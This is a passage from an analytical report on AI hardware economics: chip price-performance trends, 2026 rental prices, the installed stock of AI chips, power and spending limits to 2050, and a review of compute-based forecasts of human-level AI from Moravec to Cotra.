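The last row comes from Epoch AI, which divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 therefore gets the same score for 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers as for 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit ones. The 90% confidence interval for the yearly improvement in performance per dollar is 36% to 66%.

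Most of the improvement came from new generations of chips. The H100's performance per dollar rose by only a quarter in almost three years, as its price fell from about $30,000 to $26,000 before adjusting for inflation. Average performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The estimated growth rate depends on the fitting method because the trend contains one large step. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. But a comparison over a longer period supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100, which is also about 49% a year.

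Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay to have them made, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit. This makes the custom chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer, but it doesn't create the trend. In Epoch's data, the average for Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and Blackwell chips rose 2.8-fold over the period, slightly more than the 2.5-fold rise for all chips.

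### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% in November 2026, but the data behind it end in 2025. Chips have since become harder to get, partly because of a memory shortage. Epoch AI estimates that memory already made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024.

TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says memory prices have risen more than 400% since the start of 2024 and prices for servers with AI chips by at least 20% to 30%. Some suppliers asked for up to 45% more after customers had signed contracts. Nvidia told large customers to expect a further rise of more than 15% on systems shipping from early 2027.

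These increases have probably slowed the improvement in purchase prices but not reversed it. If chips kept improving at 49% a year and server prices rose by 20% to 30% in one year, a dollar would still buy 15% to 24% more computation than the year before. This estimate is rough because it combines a trend in chip prices with a rise in whole-server prices.

Rents, however, have clearly risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents have risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year, although old chips normally get cheaper.

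Chip rents are also volatile. H100 rents rose by 22% in the month to early September, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news article. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the rent for a B300 fell 7% in November to $7.19, after new American export rules left Asian data centres with spare chips. That was still 58% more than a year earlier. EconoTimes gives $10.85 for the same chip at about the same time, so trend estimates should use a single index.

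Trade restrictions can affect the cost more than any of these factors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 system sells for about $600,000 internationally and reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China. At those prices, a Chinese buyer pays nearly five times as much for the same computation, a gap equal to about four years of growth in computation per dollar at 49% a year.

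### Comparison with wages

In the low and central cases, a brain-equivalent is already much cheaper than a person. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median American wage at about $24 an hour in May 2024, and the median for software developers at about $64. The table uses the H100's rental price of $2.95 an hour.

| FLOP/s to match a brain | H100s at rated speed | Rent an hour at rated speed | Rent an hour at 40% of rated speed |
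|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | $0.03 | $0.07 |
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.95 | $7.40 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $295 | $740 |

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, something other than the price of hardware is stopping AI from replacing developers. But in the high case, even an AI developer with perfect software would cost more than eleven times as much as a human one at realistic speeds, and companies would use it only for their most valuable work.

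In the high case, a brain-equivalent of computing has to become 100 times cheaper to reach today's price in the central case. If computing per dollar grows by a fraction g each year, that takes ln(100) / ln(1 + g) years, or 17.6 years at 30% growth. The next table counts from the end of November 2026 and assumes constant real wages. Its last column also assumes chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

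| Improvement a year | 10^17 FLOP/s costs what 10^15 costs today | 10^17 FLOP/s costs less than a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2052 | 2040 |
| 30% | 2044 | 2036 |
| 40% | 2040 | 2034 |
| 49% | 2038 | 2033 |

These dates assume that rents follow the cost of making chips, which they might not do if AI became much more useful. If software released tomorrow let one H100 do a developer's whole job, companies would compete for the existing H100s, and the rent would rise from $2.95 towards $64 until factories made many more chips or AI pushed developers' wages down. A brain-equivalent is cheap today partly because nobody can yet make it do the work of a brain, so rents could rise steeply during a fast takeoff.

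### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls much faster than the price of chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that a given level of performance gets about 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. Over three years, it becomes 125 to 1,000 times cheaper, while a 49% yearly improvement makes chips only 3.3 times cheaper.

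Dividing the yearly fall by the improvement in chips leaves a factor of about 3.4 to 6.7. Better software and smaller models account for much of this factor, and competition between AI companies probably accounts for some. The fall may overstate progress on real work, because developers train new small models on material that resembles well-known tests.

In 2026, AI services became cheaper while the chips they run on became more expensive to rent. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on a call in November that the price of tokens, the pieces of text AI companies charge for, had fallen nearly 60% since May. She also said customers renewing contracts for older chips were paying up to twice their original rate, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports. With prices down 60%, a chip has to produce 2.5 times as many tokens to earn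 the same amount. Better software can make this possible, though average prices also fall when customers move to cheaper models.

Software matters even more during a fast takeoff. At a 49% yearly improvement, hardware gets only about 18% cheaper in six months. If the cost of AI work fell tenfold in that time, nearly all of the drop would have to come from software. Better software could also make the high-case dates earlier, since an AI that needed 10^17 FLOP/s at first might soon need much less.

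Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make a task cheaper to complete. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Newer models may also use more tokens for each task. If the price of a token falls by 60% but a task uses three times as many, the task costs 20% more.

Failed attempts and human checking add to the cost as well. If a person checks every attempt, then on average:

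cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose an AI's attempt at a task costs $1, checking it takes $20 of somebody's time, and half of the attempts succeed. Each completed task then costs $42. Making the AI ten times cheaper lowers this only to $40.20, while raising the success rate to 80% at the original price lowers it to $26.25. For work that people have to check, reliability can matter far more than the price of computation.

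### How much further hardware prices can fall

Physics limits how little energy a chip can use for each operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated this limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and the energy lost through leaking current. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations on 4-bit numbers per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

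Chips will reach that limit around 2038 if efficiency doubles every two years, or around 2046 if it doubles every three. A chip at the limit could perform about 10^17 operations a second on 20 watts, so it could match the brain's energy efficiency even in the high case, provided that 4-bit numbers were precise enough.

A second estimate allows for less improvement in chips. In Epoch's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) modelled how far transistors can shrink and how many processing cores fit on a graphics chip. They expected progress to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, which is only 1.5 to 15 times the H100's 32-bit speed. But the limit applies to the speed of a single chip, and manufacturers could still make chips cheaper or better suited to low-precision arithmetic.

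Prices can keep falling after efficiency stops improving, but not below the cost of electricity. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 11 cents an hour. Even if the hardware were free, the rent would fall only about 26-fold. If chips were also 200 times as efficient, the price of computing could fall at most about 5,300-fold.

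That is enough for the hundredfold fall the high case requires, but not for today's trend to last until 2050. An improvement of 49% a year until then would require a 10,000-fold fall. At 40% a year, the fall would be about 2,400-fold, which would be possible only if the hardware itself became almost free. At 30% it would be about 430-fold, and at 20% only 67-fold.

Lower profit margins could provide part of the fall, but only once. Nvidia has about three quarters of its revenue left after paying the direct cost of what it sells, so selling at cost would cut its chip prices by at most a factor of four, equivalent to about three and a half years of improvement at 49% a year. A technology other than CMOS could remove the limit, but no alternative is close to replacing it in AI data centres.

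## How many brain-equivalents the world's AI hardware could hold by 2050

By mid-2026, buyers had received AI chips with the combined speed of about 33 million H100s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is 33 million brain-equivalents, or one for every 240 people. If the stock doubles every year until 2030 and then grows 30% a year, there will be one brain-equivalent per person around 2040. The date could easily be 13 years earlier or 18 years later, because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs.

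### The installed stock

The figure of 33 million comes from multiplying two of Epoch AI's results. The quarterly sales that Epoch lists add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of June 2025. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports Epoch's finding that the total speed of all AI chips sold so far rose 2.6-fold over the next twelve months. Epoch may have revised the earlier quarters since then, so the figure is approximate.

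| Date | H100-equivalents sold so far |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 million |
| End of 2025 | about 20 million |
| Middle of 2026 | about 33 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the total for the end of 2025. Other sources give lower figures. The Decoder reported 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 (*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*), and Satariano, Mozur and colleagues still gave 20 million in the summer of 2026 (*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*).

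Growth in AI chip sales has slowed. Epoch AI's best-known estimate, 3.3-fold a year with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, covers sales since 2022. It includes the rush of 2023, when Nvidia's new H100 met the demand that ChatGPT had created and quarterly sales grew about sixfold a year. Epoch AI now puts growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. Hints of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. By contrast, shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

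### How Epoch turns sales into a stock

Nvidia, the largest seller, publishes its revenue from AI computing but not the number of chips it sells each quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers get from one to the other. They use Nvidia's comments on its earnings to split the revenue between chip models, divide by the price of each model, and multiply by its speed relative to an H100. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, Epoch's estimates are:

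- Buyers spent about $23.3 billion on B300s.
- At $43,000 each, that bought 541,000 chips.
- Each one is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so they added 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, not counting China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is close enough for projections that span decades. Its estimates for other makers are weaker. For Google, Epoch has to estimate both what the company spends on chips and what each one costs, and it is least confident in its figures for Amazon. Most of Epoch's ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction.

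Epoch thinks that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips. This hardly matters while sales grow this fast, but it would if growth slowed. For example, if sales grew 30% a year and chips lasted five years, 27% of all the computing power ever sold would be out of service.

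### AI 2027's forecast

The hardware forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027* has been fairly accurate so far. In *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, Dean (2025) predicted that the world's stock of AI hardware would grow about 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, because each year chips would improve 1.35-fold and factories would produce 1.65 times as many. Dean expected production to be limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that connects processors to that memory. Suppliers planned to expand both about 1.6-fold a year. Dean thought they would manage twofold, but that harder manufacturing would offset part of the gain.

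| | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million at the current pace |
| Power for AI data centres, 2025 | 15 GW | 29.6 GW |
| Spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year |

The power figure in the last column is from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Dean allowed 750 watts for each H100-equivalent, including everything else in the data centre. By Stanford's figures, the chips alone took about 690 watts each, and cooling, networking and other equipment brought the total to 1,700 watts. So growth in computing power has needed far more electricity than Dean expected, as well as more money.

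Dean also predicted that the leading AI company would use about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and Epoch reports that OpenAI's plans are in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for that year. A shortage of chips is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the scenario, but none of this supports its fast takeoff, because the forecast of chip production was largely independent of the takeoff.

### Three paths to 2050

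If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The AI chips sold by mid-2026 could perform 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 0.4% of that. Those chips would equal 3.3 billion brains if a brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, but only 330,000 if it performs 10^17.

The next table is arithmetic from stated assumptions, not a forecast. All three paths start from 33 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and run to the middle of each year shown:

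- Boom: 3.3-fold growth a year until 2030, then 1.3-fold.
- Doubling: twofold growth a year until 2030, then 1.3-fold.
- Steady: 1.3-fold growth a year throughout.

| Path | FLOP/s per brain | Brain-equivalents in 2030 | In 2040 | In 2050 | Passes 8 billion in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 10^13 | 390 billion | 5.4 trillion | 74 trillion | 2027 |
| Boom | 10^15 | 3.9 billion | 54 billion | 740 billion | 2033 |
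| Boom | 10^17 | 39 million | 540 million | 7.4 billion | 2050 |
| Doubling | 10^13 | 53 billion | 730 billion | 10 trillion | 2027 |
| Doubling | 10^15 | 530 million | 7.3 billion | 100 billion | 2040 |
| Doubling | 10^17 | 5.3 million | 73 million | 1 billion | 2058 |
| Steady | 10^13 | 9.4 billion | 130 billion | 1.8 trillion | 2029 |
| Steady | 10^15 | 94 million | 1.3 billion | 18 billion | 2047 |
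| Steady | 10^17 | 940,000 | 13 million | 180 million | 2064 |

The dates in the last column depend more on how much computing power a brain is assumed to have than on how fast the chip industry grows. Raising the brain estimate from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s delays them by 23 to 35 years, while switching from the boom path to the steady one delays them by at most 14 years. Even a population a fifth larger would delay them by less than a year.

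The current growth rate of 2.5-fold a year lies between the boom and doubling paths. If it lasted until mid-2030, the central case would pass eight billion brain-equivalents in 2037.

The steady path is almost certainly too low for the next few years. Buyers added about 20 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, and on this path they would add only 10 million the following year. Even if sales stopped growing, the stock would reach about 114 million by 2030, compared with 94 million on the steady path. The stock would follow the steady path only if demand collapsed or something stopped production, such as a war over Taiwan.

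### Electricity

Eight billion H100s at one kilowatt each would need 8 terawatts. Power stations worldwide generate about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of roughly 3.5 terawatts. In the central case, today's chips therefore could not match humanity even if they used all the world's electricity.

Newer chips need less power for the same work. The table below assumes that each H100-equivalent initially needs 1.7 kilowatts and that this halves every three years, close to the rate in Dean's forecast. It caps the total improvement at 200-fold, roughly the limit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for current transistor technology.

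| Path | Power in 2030 | In 2040 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 2.7 TW | 3.7 TW | 6.4 TW |
| Doubling | 0.36 TW | 0.5 TW | 0.9 TW |
| Steady | 0.06 TW | 0.09 TW | 0.15 TW |

The boom path fails this test within four years because it would need more than twice the generating capacity of the United States, which Dean put at 1.28 terawatts in 2025. Growth at the current pace of 2.5-fold a year would require about 0.9 terawatts by 2030, a quarter of the world's electricity, which also looks out of reach.

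The doubling path is difficult but conceivable. It would take about a tenth of the electricity the world generates today by 2030, twelve times what AI data centres needed in late 2025. Epoch's count puts 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States. If that share held, American data centres would need about 260 gigawatts, a fifth of the country's 2025 generating capacity. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, but growing that fast is much harder for a whole grid than for one company.

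Electricity constrains the doubling path less after 2030 if efficiency keeps improving. If efficiency stopped improving after a tenfold gain, the path would need 17 terawatts by 2050, about five times the world's current electricity generation.

### Factories and money

Chip factories could probably make enough chips to keep the stock on the doubling path until 2030. Dean expected the supply of silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips, to become the main limit after 2027 and to slow growth in the number of chips to 1.25-fold a year. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, sales of computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027 and 1.7-fold a year after that, the stock would reach about 750 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030, compared with 530 million on the doubling path.

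Growth over the two decades after that depends on how much faster chips of a given size become. If they improve only tenfold between 2026 and 2050 and last five years, reaching 100 billion H100-equivalents would require factories to produce about 120 times the area of AI chips that Dean expected for 2026. Production would have to grow 22% a year for 24 years. Dean put the expansion of the relevant production lines at about 15% a year, enough for a 29-fold increase. AI chips could also take a larger share of what the factories make, but Dean already expected that share to rise from 3% in 2023 to as much as 40% by 2027.

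Spending is the more immediate limit. Epoch estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Assume that a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, as it did until the end of 2025. The required spending in 2030 then depends on how fast sales of computing power grow:

| Yearly growth in sales | Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 |
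|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 121% | $24 trillion |
| 2.5-fold | 68% | $8 trillion |
| 2-fold | 34% | $3.2 trillion |

The top row would require about a fifth of world output. Even the middle row may cost too much, because the biggest builders are running out of their own money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projects that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings.

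A forecast by the market research firm IDC fits the doubling path well. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes IDC as expecting investment in AI infrastructure to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to over $1 trillion in 2029. IDC must be counting more narrowly than Epoch, but its forecast implies growth of 33% a year. If chips also improve by 49% a year, the computing power sold doubles every year.

If price-performance improves 30% a year, AI computing power can grow 1.3-fold a year after 2030 with no increase in spending. The doubling path would cost a little under $2 trillion a year in 2050 at that rate of improvement, assuming that hardware lasts five years and that each H100-equivalent initially costs about $30,000, including the data centre. At 20% improvement it would cost about $12 trillion, which only a much richer world could afford.

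These tests assume an economy much like today's. AI that could design chips, build power stations and run factories would loosen all the limits, and Epoch says that growth at the leading companies' recent pace would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up the economy. But then rapid growth in hardware would be a result of powerful AI, so the boom path is not a reason to expect powerful AI by 2030.

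### Epoch's study of scaling to 2030

Epoch's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* considered four possible limits on the growth of the largest training runs: electricity, chips, training data, and delays as chips exchange information during training. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chips as the tightest constraints.

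At 40% of rated speed, such a run would occupy 32 million H100-equivalents for six months. That is about as many as the world had bought by mid-2026. In 2030 it would be 6% of the world's stock on the doubling path and a third on the steady path. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 9% of all those sold, so one company could plausibly have enough on the doubling path. Two years of data have therefore made the study's conclusion about chips look more secure.

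Electricity is still the harder part. At the efficiency assumed above, the run would need about 22 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated past growth to project that the largest single site would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, so a company would have to spread the run over several sites. The largest sites have since grown faster. The study found that their computing power doubled every nine months, while Epoch's figure from June 2026 is every seven months.

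The leading companies' computing power also cannot grow faster than the world total indefinitely. In an example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow no faster than chip production.

### Why a brain-equivalent is not a worker

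Much of the hardware is used for things other than running AI workers. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and serving customers. The five best-equipped AI developers used about 6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year. Other chips are used, for example, to run smaller models or to choose what people see on Instagram. Little of this capacity is idle, since Epoch AI found that demand for AI-generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

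The human side of the comparison is just as uncertain, and eight billion brain-equivalents is not a special threshold. A machine can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while a person in a full-time job works about 2,000, and fewer than half of the world's people have jobs. If 3.6 billion people work full time, about 820 million brain-equivalents running constantly would match their hours. In the central case, the doubling path reaches that number in 2032, compared with 2040 for eight billion.

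An AI may also need much less computation than a brain to do the same work. Dean expected the leading company in late 2027 to use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies of a superhuman AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Dean expected the company to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so 6% is about one million. Each H100-equivalent would then do the thinking of 50 people, compared with one in the central case. That implies about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s to match one person, near the bottom of the range for brains. The figure depends on algorithms and specialised chips that didn't exist when Dean wrote.

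One copy of an AI running at 50 times normal speed is more useful than 50 copies running at normal speed, because the 50 may have to wait for one another's results. The fast copy gets through a year of thinking in about a week, but it still has to wait for any experiment that takes a month.

Memory also affects the conversion from hardware to brain-equivalents. Epoch now rates chips by how many requests they can serve at once when AI agents work through long documents or large programs. In its standard case, each request already has 262,000 tokens stored in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 instead of 2.6-fold, mostly because Nvidia's newer chips have more and faster memory and better links between chips. A GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as an H200. These capacities are calculated, and when Epoch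 checked them with a real model, the GB300 achieved about half the expected rate. The gain was also unusually large, and Epoch expects only a 2.2-fold improvement from the GB300 to the next generation.

Better software can outweigh all of this. The estimate Tadepalli relied on most is that the computation needed to run a model of fixed ability falls 3.2-fold a year. If this continues, the same chips can do about 100 times as much work after four years, a gain as large as the difference between the central and high cases.

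A leading developer may therefore already have enough chips for a large AI workforce. The table assumes that the developer devotes half of its computing power to AI researchers and gets 40% of the chips' rated speed. It uses OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 and a tenth of the doubling path's total in 2030.

| FLOP/s per AI researcher | Researchers, end of 2025 | Researchers, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
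| 10^13 | 35 million | 1 billion |
| 10^15 | 350,000 | 11 million |
| 10^17 | 3,500 | 110,000 |

If human-level AI had arrived at the end of 2025 and needed 10^17 FLOP/s, it would have given one company thousands of extra researchers, about as many as were already working on frontier AI. In 2030 the same AI could add about 30 times as many within weeks, without any new chips. A later arrival would therefore make a fast takeoff more likely, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments slowed the new researchers.

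## What compute has implied about dates

Since at least 1988, forecasters have used computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. They have usually predicted the computing power well but the arrival of AI badly, because the date also depends on how much computation such an AI needs, which nobody can check in advance.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec assumed that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster computers. If so, human-level AI should arrive at about the time computers match the brain. In 1988, he expected that to happen around 2010. Computers reached the speed he had projected for 2010 in 2008, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. But in 2010 no AI was close to human level.

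Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power wasn't the main reason his forecast was wrong. According to Alexander, Moravec used 10^13 FLOP/s. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, an estimate a hundred times as high would have moved his date for human-level AI to about 2020, which was still too early.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave a later date, predicting that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. In *Power and Presence*, a book chapter from the same year, he put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. Grace (2015) found that real prices had stayed close to his extrapolation, with a billion FLOP/s costing about $3 instead of about $1. In late 2025, $1,000 spent on Nvidia's B300 chips bought about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is within a factor of two of Moravec's figure for the brain,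 which is impressive for a 27-year forecast, although an instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP.

Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that strong AI would arrive in 2023. He estimated at the time that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, which corresponds to 20 H100s. That hardware was available in 2023 for about $600,000, but strong AI had not arrived. Kurzweil is better known for a later date, 2029, which is still in the future.

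Both men compared the speed of a running computer with that of a brain, and left out the computation needed to train the AI.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much training compute that would take, so she made several biology-based guesses, which she called anchors. The table uses the medians and weights from a summary by Epoch AI.

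| Anchor | What it assumes training takes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Learning from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15–20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Learning from tasks of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Learning from tasks of up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15–20% |
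| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are far too low. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, while Alexander gives them 20% and 15%.

The three network anchors carry most of the weight. They depend on the horizon, which is how much experience an AI needs before it can tell whether a change in its behaviour helped. For somebody playing a slot machine this takes a second, but for somebody starting a company it may take ten years. The calculation goes like this:

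- A brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra raised this to 10^16 for an AI, because the things people build are often less efficient than the things that evolve.
- At about 10 FLOP a second for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network), the AI has 10^15 parameters.
- Past networks suggest that training one this large takes about 10^14 examples.
- If each example takes H seconds of experience, training takes 10^16 × 10^14 × H, or 10^30 × H FLOP.

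The horizon H could be anything from one second to a billion seconds, and Cotra called it her largest source of uncertainty.

The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds of animal life by 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 FLOP/s for each animal. The figure for each animal is based on a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes greatly outnumber other animals. The genome anchor gives the AI only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters but a horizon of years.

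### From training compute to a median of 2052

Cotra then estimated how much training compute a developer could afford in each year, using three trends:

- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.
- A dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the amount doubles every 2.5 years.
- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years.

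The medium-horizon anchor shows how these produce a date. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Algorithms are by then four times as efficient as in 2020, so this is equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. After that, the three trends together multiply effective compute by 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32, or about 2.5, each year. Reaching 3 × 10^34 FLOP takes another 19 years, which gives 2044.

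Cotra's full model replaces each single figure with a wide range and limits how far prices can fall and algorithms can improve. It gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could quickly help build AI for other tasks. The first transformative system could therefore be smaller and have a shorter horizon. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to about two and a half years at the growth rate above.

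Her 2022 figures imply a chance of almost 4% a year in the late 2030s but only 1% a year in the 2040s. The drop reflects the limit on spending. A company can raise its spending on a training run from $10 million to $10 billion fairly quickly, but it can't then raise it another thousandfold as quickly.

### Passing a lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real systems. Before any adjustment, it is 10^24 FLOP, the computation a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in about 10^9 seconds.

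The next table compares this with the training compute of some well-known models. OpenAI hasn't published figures for GPT-4 or its later models, so the figures for those are outside estimates.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | over 10^26 | over 100 |
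| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 50 |

On the central estimate of the brain's computing power, training GPT-4 used about 20 times the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and GPT-4 wasn't at human level. Models also passed one lifetime without reaching human level under much lower and higher estimates. If a brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, GPT-3 had already used 30 lifetimes, and even at 10^17, GPT-4.5 had used more than one.

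So a lifetime of computation isn't enough to produce human-level AI with the methods developers have used so far. It might be enough with a better method, since a person develops human-level intelligence with that amount. Passing 10^24 also doesn't show how much more computation today's methods need.

Cotra raised the median to 10^28 because she expected the raw figure to be too low. The raw figure implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft, had already used enough computation to be transformative. She also reasoned that people's inventions are usually less efficient than nature's.

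Developers may have passed the adjusted figure too. It assumes 2020 algorithms, and if efficiency has tripled every year since mid-2020, GPT-4.5's 10^26 FLOP were equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra gave that anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, so the forecast hardly changes.

The brain's advantage could come from learning more efficiently or from a head start from evolution. The genome can't store a finished brain, because it has fewer than 10^9 bytes and the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. The head start could instead be a general wiring plan and good learning rules. If so, an efficient way to learn exists and takes little information to describe, though that doesn't make it easy to find.

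### Whether biology's costs transfer

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue that begins with Moravec's failed forecast. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year computers can draw 20 watts. AI uses energy completely differently from a brain, and he sees no reason to think it uses computation similarly. Comparing computation only looks better because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

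This objection is strong against treating the estimate of the brain's computation as the amount an AI will need, but weaker against treating biology as an upper limit, which is how Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If researchers usually find good algorithms soon after they get the hardware to run them, they should match biology by the time they have as much computation, or sooner if biology is wasteful.

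The computation a human brain performs in a lifetime has already failed as an upper limit on what advanced AI would require, so the remaining candidate is the computation performed over the course of evolution. But that figure, 10^41 FLOP, is too large to rule out much, and it excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

Yudkowsky also argued that better algorithms do more than reduce the computing power old methods need. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, a Go program using 2006 methods should have matched AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He thought this was plainly false.

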